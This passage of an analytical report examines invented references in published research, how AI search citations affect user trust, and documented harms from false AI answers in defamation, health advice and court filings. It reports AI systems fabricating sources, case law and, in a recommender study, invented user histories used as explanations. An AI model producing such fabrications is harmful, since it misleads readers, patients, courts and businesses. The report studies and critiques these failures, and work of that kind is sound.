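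Both accounts can be right, because the 85.3% covers only preprints that journals went on to publish. An editor who rejects a bad manuscript also keeps out its invented references, even without noticing them. But the reference lists of manuscripts good enough to publish apparently get little scrutiny.

### Two very different estimates for biomedicine

In the same month, *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, covering almost 2.5 million PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in January and early February 2026.

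Both studies found that the problem grew quickly from 2024, but their estimates of its size differ greatly. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained twice as many invented references in August 2025 alone as Topaz and colleagues found in three years.

Part of the apparent gap comes from comparing a share of references (0.27%) with a share of papers ("one in 458"). PubMed Central papers have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means one invented reference for every seven papers. If invented references cluster, far fewer than one paper in seven will contain any. Across Zhao and colleagues' four collections, the share of papers with an unmatched reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points. If the rise in PubMed Central was near the bottom of that range, as the partial figures suggest, about one more paper in 50 had an unmatched reference. The share with an invented reference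 could be higher, because a paper that would have had an unmatched reference anyway does not add to the rise.

One in 50 is still nine times the rate in *The Lancet*. Clustering cannot explain the rest of the gap, because it changes how many papers contain invented references but not the total number of invented references. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, while Zhao and colleagues' rate implies almost 1,400, or 27 times as many.

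The most likely explanation is that Topaz and colleagues left out the references most likely to be invented. According to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that the PubMed index assigns to each paper, and excluded the other 23%. A paper that does not exist has no such number, so an invented reference could enter the audit only with a made-up number or another paper's number.

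This exclusion could account for the whole gap. In 10,000 papers with 51 references each, about 117,000 references would have no identifier. If the roughly 1,300 invented references missing from the *Lancet* count were all in this group, they would make up only 1.1% of it, which is plausible. Running Zhao and colleagues' title search separately on references with and without identifiers would test this.

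Strict confirmation probably matters too. According to Badalova and Mayr's comparison of the two studies, Topaz and colleagues counted a reference only if its details did not match the identifier's record and they could not find its title in major databases. They estimated that 91% of these references were fabricated, but Practical Neurology notes that they did not estimate how many fabrications they missed. Their search might also find a real paper whose title a model had badly garbled, when Zhao and colleagues' search would not.

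An analysis by *Nature* suggests that the *Lancet* figure is too low. Grounded AI's software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025, drawn at random from five large publishers, by how suspicious their references looked. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and 13 remained unclear.

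That is about one publication in 62. At a rate of one in 458, about nine publications would have been affected, not 65. The comparison is rough because *Nature*'s sample covered all subjects and included book chapters and conference papers. The true share in the sample is probably higher, because the journalists checked only the top 100 publications and the software had found some risk in a few hundred others. Naddaf and Quill extrapolate that more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million publications from 2025 are affected. This estimate is rough because smaller publishers may check references less carefully.

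### Computer science conferences

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked all 17,842 papers from three major computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. They used a program to find references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's conferences but matched no known title. They then checked these candidates by hand, stopping at the first invented reference in each paper.

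They confirmed invented references in 295 papers. The share of papers with invented references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP, the last conference of that year. The share with faulty references of any kind is probably higher, because the program ignored many citations to work in other fields. However, some of the references counted as invented may only be corrupted, because a citation counted as invented if a similar paper existed but at least two details were wrong.

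The hand check confirmed an invented reference in only 10% of the 2,950 papers that the program flagged. The share was 5% for papers with one flagged reference, 61% for those with four, and 100% for the ten papers with nine or more. In *Testing Our Foundations*, which covers computing education, a similar check reduced 464 candidates to 30 invented references in 14 papers.

Estimates for a single conference can also differ widely. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) cites an analysis that found at least 53 accepted papers with an invented reference at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. But Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) estimate in *Phantom References* that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers had at least two invented references. NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 papers that year, so over 250 papers would have had them.

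Russinovich and colleagues also count real works with largely wrong author lists, which explains some of the difference. Their program, RefChecker, flagged half of the sound references in Badalova and Mayr's small test. For this study it searched the web again for unresolved references, and requiring two failures per paper should remove many isolated false alarms. The figure still needs to be checked by hand before anyone relies on it.

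### Which tools the authors used

These counts say little about how reliable AI search is, because nobody knows which tool, if any, produced most of the references. The published rate is the product of three shares:

published rate = share of references from models × share of those invented × share that people miss

For example, arXiv's rate of 0.39% would result if models supplied 5% of references, invented 20% of those, and people missed 39% of the invented ones. With the same miss rate, it would also result if models supplied half of all references and invented only 2% of those. The first case might fit authors who occasionally ask a chatbot to cite from memory, and the second might fit widespread use of a search tool.

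Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research agents may explain why the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, but this is speculative. Topaz and colleagues attribute the timing in biomedicine to the delay of 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, which does not apply to preprints. More authors may also have come to trust chatbots.

The known cases involve several uses of AI, and some did not begin with a search. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that the journal *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. Its authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references in the published version could not be found in public databases. For another retracted paper, on medical ethics, a US high-school student had used AI to find and understand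 sources.

Some authors may copy an invented reference without using a language model. Sakai and colleagues point out that faulty entries can come from Google Scholar or reference-management software. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that match no real publication and appear only because other papers cite them. Paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, may be responsible for other invented references. In one surgical journal, the same two people were core co-authors of 11 papers that together contained 15 fabricated references.

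Published papers also lag behind the models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the 2023 test in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references were invented. They found that recent models, such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invent references when given the same prompts, though some models still do. They classify the original finding as "expired", meaning that the effect has fallen to a fifth of its original size or less on their fitted trend. Under that definition, up to 11% of references could still be invented. But a paper published in 2025 may contain references from a model that few people still use, so the rate of invented references in published papers could keep rising for some time after the models improve.

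### Rules at conferences and on arXiv

Conferences have imposed the harshest penalties. ICLR, another large AI conference, treats hallucinated references as a breach of its code of ethics and rejects the papers without review. For its 2026 meeting, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for people to check. The organizers told *Nature* that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations, but would not say how many they rejected.

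The chairs of ACL 2026 rejected more than 100 papers that they had already accepted, after a program flagged the references and people confirmed that the works did not exist. The association's executive later required the authors to go through the normal resubmission process. NeurIPS was more lenient with its 2025 papers. Its board said it was monitoring the use of LLMs, and the blog post describes the leadership as uncertain what to do.

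arXiv announced its own rule in May 2026. An author who submits unchecked model output risks a one-year ban, and hallucinated references are among the examples that CERN Courier (2026) lists. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence" of hallucination by AI. After the ban, as Tay explains, a peer-reviewed venue must accept any further paper before the author can post it on arXiv.

Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Software can check reference lists for about four US cents per paper, as in one of Russinovich and colleagues' scans, but people still have to confirm the references it flags. arXiv's threshold is also hard to apply because an invented reference does not prove that a model wrote it or that the paper's author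 used one. ACL's rule is easier to apply because it covers invented references "whether human-authored or LLM-generated".

### Correction or retraction

Publishers differ in how they treat submissions with invented references. Springer Nature told *Nature* that it withdraws them. Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct. Johnston's journal, which Taylor & Francis publishes, bars the authors from resubmitting the work. IOP Publishing now screens submissions to all the journals it owns.

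There is less agreement on how to handle papers already in print. In a commentary on the *Lancet* audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara favour retraction, partly because it might make other authors check their references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Topaz and the integrity researcher David Resnik would retract a paper only if the invented references matter to its conclusions. Topaz gives the example of a paper in which 18 of 30 references appear to be fabricated.

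It seems better to judge a paper's findings by whether they depend on the invented references. An invented reference in a list of background reading doesn't change an experiment's data, but a review article uses its sources as evidence and loses some of it when they are invented. Still, even one invented reference shows that the authors did not check their list, which is a good reason to look closely at the rest of the paper.

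Most affected papers have received neither a correction nor a retraction. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the 2,810 papers his team flagged remained uncorrected. In November 2025, a Springer Nature pharmacy journal published a paper that cites a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to a cofounder of Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions. The journal had not updated the paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

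Taylor & Francis acted faster on an editorial about academic freedom in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education*. The journal published it in May 2026, and the publisher had retracted it by November because the authors, who were the journal's own editors, could not explain the fake references (Retraction Watch, *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references*, 2026).

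## How people respond to citations and explanations

Authors and reviewers often miss invented references, even though checking sources is part of their work. People who use AI search have less reason to check, and browsing records show that they rarely open the cited pages. Experiments suggest that links make them slightly more trusting, even when one of the links is bad.

### How often people open the sources

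Readers usually have to open a cited page to find out whether it supports a claim. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Pew Research Center, 2025) tracked the browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 18% produced an AI Overview. Participants clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits to results pages that had one, and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no overview, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

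At a click rate of 1%, an overview would get about ten clicks on its sources per thousand views. If it cited three pages and the clicks were spread evenly, each page would get only three or four.

The 1% is a rough figure because Pew did not record the overviews people saw. It repeated the searches in April and noted up to three cited sources for each. If Google had changed the sources by then, or if someone had clicked a fourth source, Pew would not have counted the click. But when a page appeared in both the overview and the ordinary results, Pew attributed any click on it to the overview. Even if the true rate was three times as high, people would still have opened no cited source on 97% of visits.

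Pew's comparison does not show that overviews cause people to click less, since Google may show them mostly for questions that a sentence or two can answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same records in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, controlling for query length and wording and for differences between people. The gap in clicks remained, but they say observational data cannot establish the cause.

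*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomized experiment from January and February 2026 in which 1,065 people in the US used a browser extension for two weeks. For some of them, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. This is a 38% reduction, which Agarwal (2026) revised to 39.8% in a July presentation. Overviews therefore make people less likely to come across another page that contradicts a wrong answer.

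ChatGPT seems to send people to other sites less often than Google does. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) reports that in US desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025, 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries.

These two rates are hard to compare. A session can include many questions, and ChatGPT answers some without searching the web, so there may be no source to open. If only a quarter of sessions involved a search, and all the visits came from those, their rate would be about 22%. It is more telling that 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to another site in the ten months, compared with 9.6% for Google. However, people without a ChatGPT account could not use its search feature until February 2025.

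A visit is not necessarily a check either, since someone may follow a link to buy a product or use a tool.

### Links and trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral ran a preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024 to test how links affect trust. All participants read the same answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The answers came from an early version of Google's AI Overviews. One group saw them labelled as AI-generated, with no links. Another saw them as ordinary search results. The other groups saw the AI label with one addition, such as links or coloured highlighting.

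Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The trust score is the average of these ratings, with the bias rating reversed. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

| Comparison | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search label, compared with AI label | +0.043 | +0.141 |
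| Links, compared with no links | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| One bad link, compared with all valid links | −0.021 | −0.008 |
| Highlighting, compared with no highlighting | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Only doubtful claims highlighted, compared with both doubtful and supported claims | −0.338 | −0.490 |

Links raised trust by 0.091 points, which is small on a scale where ratings typically varied by more than a point. The effect is also less certain than the main analysis suggests, because it treats each person's nine ratings as independent. Li and Aral also ran a test that avoids this problem by randomly reshuffling people among the groups. The p-value for links was 0.03, which implies a plausible range of about 0.01 to 0.17 points for the effect. In the same test, the difference in trust between the AI label and the ordinary search label could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.27).

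For seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral prepared a version with one bad link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Trust in these versions was 0.021 points lower than in the versions with only valid links, a difference that could be due to chance. They conclude that links raise trust even when they are hallucinated or broken.

This conclusion is a little too strong. The effect of a bad link plausibly lies between a fall of about 0.05 points and a rise of 0.01, so one bad link might cancel half of the gain from having links. The estimate for irrelevant pages is so imprecise that the true loss could be larger than the whole gain. More importantly, the answers kept their other links, which were valid. The experiment therefore shows that people mostly overlook one bad link among good ones, but it didn't test how they would respond to an answer with only invented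 sources.

One unaltered answer gives some further support for the conclusion. Google's answer about fighting inflation included measures against deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links still raised trust in that answer, and inflation was one of only three topics on which the gain was statistically significant.

### Highlighting doubtful claims

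In the highlighted versions, green marked claims for which Google had found similar content online, and orange marked those for which it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points, a larger change than the increase from links.

Li and Aral write that highlighting lowers trust whether the system's confidence is high or low, but the experiment cannot show this because no version had only green highlighting. If the version with only orange highlighting and the version with both colors appeared about equally often, the figures in the table imply that orange alone lowered trust by about a third of a point, while both colors together had almost no effect.

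A fall in trust may also be the right response. The researchers highlighted claims in orange if they had found conflicting evidence, so readers who became more doubtful were using the highlighting as intended. A company that judged the feature by average trust would probably drop it, although it seems to be more informative than links. To find out whether the highlighting helps, researchers would need to measure trust in each claim and see whether it falls only for the doubtful ones.

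### Random citations

A smaller experiment included answers in which every citation was bad. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a website ten questions of their own in March 2024. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and participants rated their trust in each one from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five, which were either valid or random. The valid citations were pages that a Google search returned for the finished answer, so GPT-4 had not used them to write it. The random ones came from other participants' questions.

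Trust was 0.39 points higher with valid citations than with no citations, and 0.13 points higher with random ones. People therefore gave random citations much less credit than valid ones, unlike in Li and Aral's experiment, probably because irrelevant sources are easier to notice when every source is irrelevant. People may also judge sources better when they have chosen the question.

Ding and colleagues say that citations increased trust even when they were random. But trust was 0.13 points higher for answers with random citations (about 870 ratings) than for answers with none (1,064 ratings), and chance could easily produce a gap that small. Their published code also treats each person's ten ratings as independent. If those ratings were correlated at 0.3, the standard errors would almost double, and even the difference between valid and random citations could be due to chance.

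### Checking and trust

Participants in the same experiment checked the citations in 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. Checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address. Of the participants who saw five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Some of these mouse movements may have been accidental, especially when an answer had five citation numbers.

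When people checked random citations, their trust averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations. The difference was not statistically significant, so Ding and colleagues conclude that answers whose random citations had been checked were trusted no more than answers without citations. The evidence for this is weak. The published statistics imply that the checked group had roughly 160 of the 193 answers. Fewer than half of the participants with citations saw random ones, and those participants checked less often, so the group may mistakenly include some answers with valid citations.

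People also gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. There are several possible reasons:

- Someone who already doubts an answer may check its sources. This is the researchers' own theory, which treats trust as a willingness not to monitor.
- Someone may check out of curiosity, see an unconvincing address and lose trust.
- Some questions may lead to both checking and doubt. For example, a person may be more careful with a question about medication than one about a film star, and also less willing to accept a three-sentence answer.

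The experiment cannot separate these because participants chose whether to check and gave only one rating, at the end. Asking for a rating before and after the check would show whether the check changed anyone's mind. Researchers could also require a random half of participants to check the sources.

Checking a bad source (a random citation) did not detectably lower people's trust in later answers.

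### Explanations that could not be true

Readers were even less sensitive to false reasons for film recommendations. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (September 2026), Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues used a recommender that finds links between films. For example, it linked *Interstellar* to *Dark Water* because both are dramas. The language model gpt-oss 120b then wrote explanations of the recommendations.

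In some cases, the researchers withheld both the user's history and the recommender's path, and the model invented a viewing history or a favourite genre. In others, they gave it the history but not the path, so it could describe the user's past viewing correctly but could only guess why the recommender had chosen the film. Of the five kinds of explanation that people rated, only the baseline used the real path.

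The researchers had 216 people and 14 LLM judges rate the explanations from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation."

| Information given to the writing model | People's average | LLM judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| No history or path; told to make the system transparent to a lay user | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| History; told to make the system transparent to a lay user | 3.57 | 3.54 |
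| History; told to write for a lay user | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| History only | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| Real path only (baseline) | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People gave the highest ratings to the explanations with an invented history and the lowest to those based on the real path. The LLM judges ranked the explanations with an invented history second, also well above the baseline. A developer who used either set of ratings to choose among the five types of explanation would reject the only type based on how the system had picked the film.

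This does not mean that people prefer false explanations, because the baseline explanations averaged only 28 words, and both people and models tended to rate longer explanations higher. The top two rows of the table are a fairer comparison because they used the same instructions and differed only in the history. People's ratings differed by 0.06 points and the judges' by 0.01, so inventing the history had almost no effect on the ratings.

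Of the six statements, people gave the lowest average rating, 3.13, to "The explanation convinces me to watch the recommended movie." The paper does not give this average for each type of explanation, so it is unclear whether invented reasons made people more or less willing to watch. Because the combined rating did not fall, any loss of persuasiveness must have been small or offset by higher ratings on other statements.

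People gave their highest average rating, 3.78, to the statement that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations. This confidence seems misplaced, because the invented explanations contained no information about how the system worked.

However, the task made the errors hard to catch. Participants judged recommendations made for other people, and the LLM judges saw only three films from each user's history. Someone who hates westerns would immediately notice "because you love westerns" in an explanation of their own recommendation, but would be much less likely to notice a reason that fit their tastes and had nothing to do with the choice.

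### Stated trust and real decisions

These ratings are weak evidence about what people do when a decision affects them. Li and Aral paid participants a fixed $2.40, and nothing depended on whether they judged the answers correctly. Someone choosing a medicine or a used car might check the sources more carefully, or might be in a hurry and not check at all. Ding and colleagues note that in other studies, higher stated trust did not always make people rely more on an AI system.

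In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding the overviews raised clicks on ordinary results by about 60% on the affected searches, but people reported the same satisfaction and ease of finding information. A survey alone would have missed this change in behaviour.

Neither trust experiment varied whether the answers were true. Li and Aral kept the text the same, and Ding and colleagues used whatever GPT-4 wrote. The experiments measured whether citations increase trust, but not whether they make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Extra trust in a correct answer does little harm and may help. To measure the harm, researchers could show people true and false answers, with and without citations, and pay them for correctly identifying which are true.

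Browsing records show what people did but not what they believed. In Pew Research Center's data, 26% of visits to search pages with an AI overview ended the browsing session, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. Some of the people who stopped after seeing an overview presumably accepted its answer, while others may have distrusted it and given up.

Agarwal and Sen's extension shows that outsiders can test designs on real searches, although Li and Aral write that only search companies can. A similar extension could hide only the links in AI Overviews for a random half of users, then record whether those users open other pages or search again.

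## Documented harm from false sources and answers

The trust experiments could not show what happens when someone acts on a false answer, but court records and news reports give some examples. The clearest involve companies that say they lost customers, and clients whose lawyers cited invented cases in court filings. Evidence of injury to patients is much weaker, and there is almost no record of harm from bad recommendations.

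### False claims about businesses and people

Late in 2024, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* reports that executives searched for the company and found the claim in the AI-written answer at the top of the results. The search box also suggested a settlement when they typed the company's name.

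According to Wolf River's complaint, as described in Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, Google's AI Overview mentioned a lawsuit and cited numerous sources, but none of them reported it. If so, a customer who read the linked pages would have had reason to doubt the claim, but people rarely open the sources cited in an AI Overview. Wolf River tried to correct the answer with Google's tools, failed, and sued for defamation in March 2025.

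On 9 January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026)). Wolf River had earlier claimed more than $24 million in damages in a letter, and the judge said this was enough notice that Google could go to federal court (Mealey's *Google’s Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026)). The $24 million is the company's own figure. The ruling settled only which court should hear the case, which still seems to be pending, so it is not yet clear how much of the lost business a court would blame on Google.

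US law is unsettled on whether companies are liable for false statements by their AI. Section 230, a law from the 1990s, broadly protects technology companies from liability for what other people post. Baughman argues in *Defamation by chatbot* that it does not protect them when their own AI generates the falsehood. She has an interest in the answer because she represents Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who is also suing Google over false statements by its AI. On 24 July, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss his suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The ruling lets the case go ahead but does not make Google liable. Search Engine Journal describes a third suit, in which the musician Ashley MacIsaac alleges that an AI Overview falsely tied him to criminal offences and led to a cancelled concert.

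Two German publishers got a remedy much faster. When users searched for Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam". The AI Overview for that search then described dubious business practices, including subscription traps. According to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*, the overview had confused the publishers with other companies. The publishers sent Google a formal warning, but a search on 10 February 2026 still returned a similar answer, as PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports.

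A Munich court held Google directly responsible for false statements in an AI-generated overview and ordered it to remove them or pay a fine. The court reasoned that the overview combined material from several pages into an independent answer rather than just showing links. The ruling is preliminary, and Google was challenging it by June, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

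Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, reports that by October a second German court had also treated AI answers as the platform's own speech. Forrester points out that an answer can be false even if every fact in it is true of somebody. Citation audits could miss this kind of error, because a page about one company's subscription traps may seem to support a sentence about another's unless the grader notices that the companies are different.

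### Health advice

In January 2026, the Guardian showed health answers from Google's AI Overviews to charities and medical experts. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* summarizes their findings. One answer told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this advice "completely incorrect" and said following it could leave a patient too unwell for treatment. Another answer listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which the head of a cancer charity said was completely wrong.

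Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that, as far as it could tell, the answers linked to reputable sources and advised people to consult an expert. Advice to see a doctor may well have prevented some harm. The reputable links are a weaker defence, because the September 2026 audit of health questions found that cited pages often did not support the statements they were cited for.

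Google also removed the overviews for two questions about the normal range for liver tests. Gizmodo repeated the searches for *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* and confirmed that the overviews were gone. The answers had given ranges without context such as the patient's age and sex, so someone could have mistaken a worrying result for a normal one. But Android Authority notes in *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) that the removal covered only specific phrases. A patient who worded the question differently may still have seen an overview.

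The charities described what could happen to a patient who followed the advice, but they did not describe an actual case. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards still lists the episode, under the title *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), so counting the monitor's entries as injuries would include some warnings.

AI answers can also do harm by being too alarming. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются. ИИ перегрузил токсикологические центры Франции* that ChatGPT and Google's AI answers have overloaded French poison centres with calls. Doctors there are afraid to discourage calls because they might miss a real poisoning. The people most at risk may be other callers, who have to wait and may never have used either product.

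### Invented cases in court

The best-known court case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by HEC Paris researcher Damien Charlotin, two New York lawyers were opposing an airline's attempt to have their client's injury claim dismissed. They used ChatGPT, which was then a chatbot and not a search product, for legal research and filed a document that cited at least six decisions that did not exist.

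The lawyers could have found the error by looking up the cases. They stood by the decisions even after the airline's lawyers and the court questioned them, and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge falsely named on an opinion. He punished them largely because they kept defending the cases.

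In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer who had used ChatGPT in a murder appeal. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, the model had invented police testimony. Someone had to compare the filing with the trial record to catch this, since a search for the cited cases would not have revealed it.

In October, a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). The judge had already ended the case as a sanction. The payment compensates the lawyers who found the false citations, but a client can lose a claim or defence when a judge ends a case because of a lawyer's mistake.

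Responsibility is harder to assign when several lawyers work on a document. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over authorities that AI had invented. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

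Some courts are trying to make lawyers check their citations before filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new court rule that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A signed statement takes little effort and makes it harder for a lawyer to claim ignorance later, although a careless lawyer may sign it without checking the citations.

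### When nobody knows where the false case came from

On 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court ruled on a criminal appeal, *State v. Smith*, in which the defence brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly and could not explain where they came from, but she denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and her client's arguments attached to them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel.

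The court did not decide how the citations arose. A commercial tracker of AI incidents still listed the case as one of 48 "documented" incidents and named generative AI as the system responsible, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). The entry mentioned the lawyer's denial, so the mistake was in the classification. Newsroom America adds that her denial does not prove that AI was not used.

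The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public prosecutor for England and Wales, also cited a nonexistent case in an official document. It referred three times to a supposed 2024 case, *R v J*, in its written record of a decision to continue prosecuting a boy for a rape he allegedly committed when he was 11. Rose (2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*) reports that the prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009.

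The boy's lawyers argued that the real case did not contain the principles she had drawn from the false one. The judges called the episode "unsatisfactory" but found that it made no difference, because the question was whether the principles were right in law. They rejected the criticisms of those principles and dismissed his challenge. They did not say how the false citation had arisen.

AI is a plausible explanation, since the CPS had admitted in July that it put AI-generated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. But the two names are similar, so the prosecutor may have misremembered one. This incident is therefore only weak evidence of AI error in a public body, while the July case is good evidence of it.

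### What the number of court cases measures

Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The figure was 1,455 on 17 May. Fake citations are the most common kind of hallucinated material, but the database also includes other AI-generated content. An accusation by the other side is not normally enough for inclusion, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

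The evidence behind some early entries is weak. In a 2023 Australian appeal, the judges said only that a man without a lawyer might have had help from a program such as ChatGPT. According to an entry from Manchester in the same year, it is unclear whether there was any formal decision. A separate UK tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), includes both suspected and confirmed cases in its total of 100.

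The database is also of little use for studying AI search, because in most cases nobody can tell whether the tool had searched for anything. Social Science Space found that no particular model was identified in most incidents up to mid-December 2025. The identified tools included ChatGPT, the AI products of two legal research companies, and Grammarly, a writing assistant.

Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves. They may have no access to a legal database and no training in looking up cases. They also bear the consequences, since there is no lawyer to fine. In *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, a 2023 Maine case, the court dismissed the complaint of a self-represented plaintiff who had cited two fabricated cases, and ordered the plaintiff to pay legal fees and costs.

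None of these totals is an error rate. The number of listed cases is roughly a product:

listed cases = filings prepared with AI × share with invented material × share that courts notice and discuss × share that Charlotin finds

The number of cases Charlotin lists can rise even when the error rate falls. Suppose AI helps with 100,000 filings in a year and 2% contain invented material. If courts discuss a quarter of those 2,000 filings and Charlotin finds 80% of the decisions, he lists 400 cases. If AI helps with 300,000 filings the next year, 1% contain invented material, and the other two rates stay the same, he lists 600.

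A falling count is just as hard to interpret. Charlotin's quarterly totals for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. That is plausible, especially since young lawyers seem to be using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier, but summer associates are not behind most of the cases.

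A delay in finding cases may also explain part of the decline. If the quarterly totals go by the date of the decision, the present database has 1,406 cases from before April and probably about 225 from April to 17 May, or about 1,630 in all. It listed only 1,455 on 17 May, so Charlotin must have added around 175 later. The totals for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way. A fair comparison would count each quarter's cases the same number of days after the quarter ended.

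Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, but that depends on how many filings people prepare with AI. Researchers could get a better estimate by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings, including citations that no judge had questioned. To estimate how many of the false citations came from AI, they would also need to compare these filings with ones from before 2022.

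### Harm that nobody records

Courts are unusually good at exposing false sources because the other side has a reason to check them and the judge often explains the result in public. Most people who receive a bad answer have neither advantage. Menczer argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) that when AI health guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. The Guardian also found that the same search could produce different overviews at different times, so a patient who repeats the search may not find the bad advice again.

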